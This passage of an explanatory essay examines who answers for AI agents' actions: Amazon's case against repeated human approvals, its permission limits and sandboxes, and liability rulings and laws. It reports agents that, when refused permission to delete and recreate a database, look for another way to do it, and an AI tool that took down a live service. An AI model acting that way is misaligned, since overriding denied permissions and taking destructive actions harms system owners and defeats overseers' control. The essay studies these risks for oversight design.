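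### Amazon's case against repeated approvals

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued that companies should stop treating human approval as the best way to control AI agents, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compared reviewers to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones. People repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions will do a good job, then an okay one, he said, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

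Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command supports the conclusion. But testers approved most of the commands even early in a session, which suggests that Brandwine overestimates how well people review at the start.

Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end", in which a person remains responsible for an agent's work throughout, even without approving each step. Every agent has its own identity, so its actions are logged as "this agent did this on behalf of Eric" instead of "Eric did this". Whoever deployed an agent therefore has to answer for an outage, even if the cause was a script that the agent wrote and ran by itself. Brandwine says the purpose is to make people think about how they deploy agents, not to scare them away from using agents.

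If an agent acts under Eric's own account, investigators may be unable to tell which deletions Eric typed and which the agent chose. If the agent has a separate identity and the log is clear, they can see whether Eric gave a reckless instruction or a reasonable one that the agent carried out badly. This evidence would be as useful to Eric's defence as to a case against him.

Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells companies services for building and running AI agents, and agents that wait for approval do less work and may attract fewer customers. AWS's *Agentic security* says customers' agents "often" act without waiting for human approval and urges security teams to keep pace. Holding the person who deployed an agent responsible also draws attention away from the company that supplied it. Brandwine may still be right about approval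 fatigue, which researchers with nothing to sell have also described.

An outage at Amazon shows how the principle can go wrong. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of the company, describes how an AI tool removed and replaced part of a live system, which took a cost-tracking service offline in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". That may be accurate, since better access controls would probably have stopped the tool. But the person who launches an agent does not always set its permissions. If an engineer gave a sensible instruction and someone else had configured the access, blaming the engineer would create a moral crumple zone, even with a good log.

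The more basic objection is that holding someone responsible afterwards does not stop an irreversible act. If an agent deletes a bank's loan records or publishes its customers' income, the bank can see from the log whom to ask, but that does not undo the damage. Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that agents can act faster than people can intercept them and that wrong outputs cannot always be taken back. Fear of the consequences may make Eric more careful beforehand, but Brandwine acknowledges that the agent has no such fear.

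Amazon therefore supplements ownership by prohibiting certain destructive actions, limiting each agent's maximum permissions and narrowing them further for each task. Brandwine describes agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, fixate on deleting and recreating it, and look for another way to do so if refused permission. Explaining why the action is forbidden gives much better results, he says, but none of these measures is foolproof.

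Anoop Deoras of AWS, another part of Amazon, puts the human check earlier. Deoras told Fortune (2026) that the person in the loop should be someone who understands what goes wrong with agents, such as the scientists who build them, and that users should not be overwhelmed. Deoras wants agents to try things out in a sandbox, a controlled environment where mistakes do no harm. If an agent deletes a copy of the loan database there, the bank still has the original. But a sandbox cannot reproduce every situation, so a bank might still require human approval for a few permanent actions. Brandwine's argument is weakest for those actions, because reviewing one request a week does not wear people down the way reviewing fifty an hour does.

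IBM reaches a similar conclusion in harsher terms. It calls for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warns that relying on humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering", according to The Next Web. The charge, which is close to Elish's, is that a company can use a reviewer to appear free of liability for a risky system. IBM has an interest too, because it sells software for governing AI. Spreading accountability widely also brings back the problem of many hands. IBM's own guidance involves business leaders, ethics boards and the heads of data, policy, products and security in governance, so a company that follows it still has to decide which of them should answer Sofia's complaint.

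### Who is legally liable

A company can be held liable for what its AI tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. A tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It was a small claim, the decision does not bind other courts and no employee had reviewed the chatbot's answer. But if a company is liable for answers that nobody reviewed, adding a reviewer is unlikely to remove that liability.

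California has turned a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the AI caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable, and they can argue that somebody else was at fault, including the person who was supposed to be watching the AI.

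How far that succeeds depends on the evidence. tianpan.co's *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026) describes a federal jury's finding that the maker of a driving system was partly liable for designing and marketing it in ways that predictably made drivers less vigilant. It concludes that responsibility followed the system's design rather than the driver's presence. That overstates the result if the case is *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), which it closely resembles. In *Benavides*, the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility for a fatal crash to Tesla and 67% to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. The criminal case in Tempe did not divide the blame in this way.

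The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some cases can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively hard to prove.

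The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can avoid liability by blaming a reviewer. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the damage, the mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A company that sold defective diagnostic software could not pay an injured patient less because a doctor should have noticed the error, though it might try to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards.

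The directive would not help Sofia because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not the purely financial harm of a refused loan. She would have to rely on data protection, consumer or discrimination law. The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but Medsker and Virmani note that it has withdrawn the proposal. Victims of a careless deployer therefore depend mainly on national rules, which generally make employers liable for mistakes their staff make at work.

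### What a reviewer needs before being held to account

A fair employer would establish what the reviewer could have done before asking why they didn't do it. Sofia's loan officer needed to see the software's income figure next to the bank statements it came from, and needed a warning that the software sometimes confuses months with years. The officer also needed time to compare the figure with the statements. If that takes three minutes and the target is 80 files an hour, the manager is responsible for most of what the officer misses.

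A loan officer who reviews an AI recommendation needs the authority to approve a loan against it, and should not be penalised for using that authority. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the Act requires a person who can override the system, while the systems in use penalise that person for doing so. The penalty can be a reprimand, a missed target or a reputation for slowing everyone down. An employer can remove most of it by excluding reasonable overrides from performance targets, even those that turn out to be mistaken.

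Employers should also judge reviewers on many cases, because even a very good reviewer will miss some errors. Suppose an officer with enough time reviews 100 files a day, the software is wrong in 2% of them and the officer catches 80% of the errors. Over 220 working days, the officer will miss about 88 errors. A court that sees only one of those files, with the error already pointed out, could mistake the miss for negligence. A sample of the officer's other decisions, or results from seeded errors, would show whether it was an ordinary miss or part of a habit of not looking.

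To judge whether the officer could properly review the decision, the bank has to keep a record of what the screen showed, how long the file was open and what the officer's targets were that day. The officer bears some responsibility if the record shows that the statements were one click away, that there was time to read them and that colleagues regularly overrode the software without trouble. If the file was open for only 45 seconds and the screen showed a summary without the statements, the lending manager should have to explain the decision.
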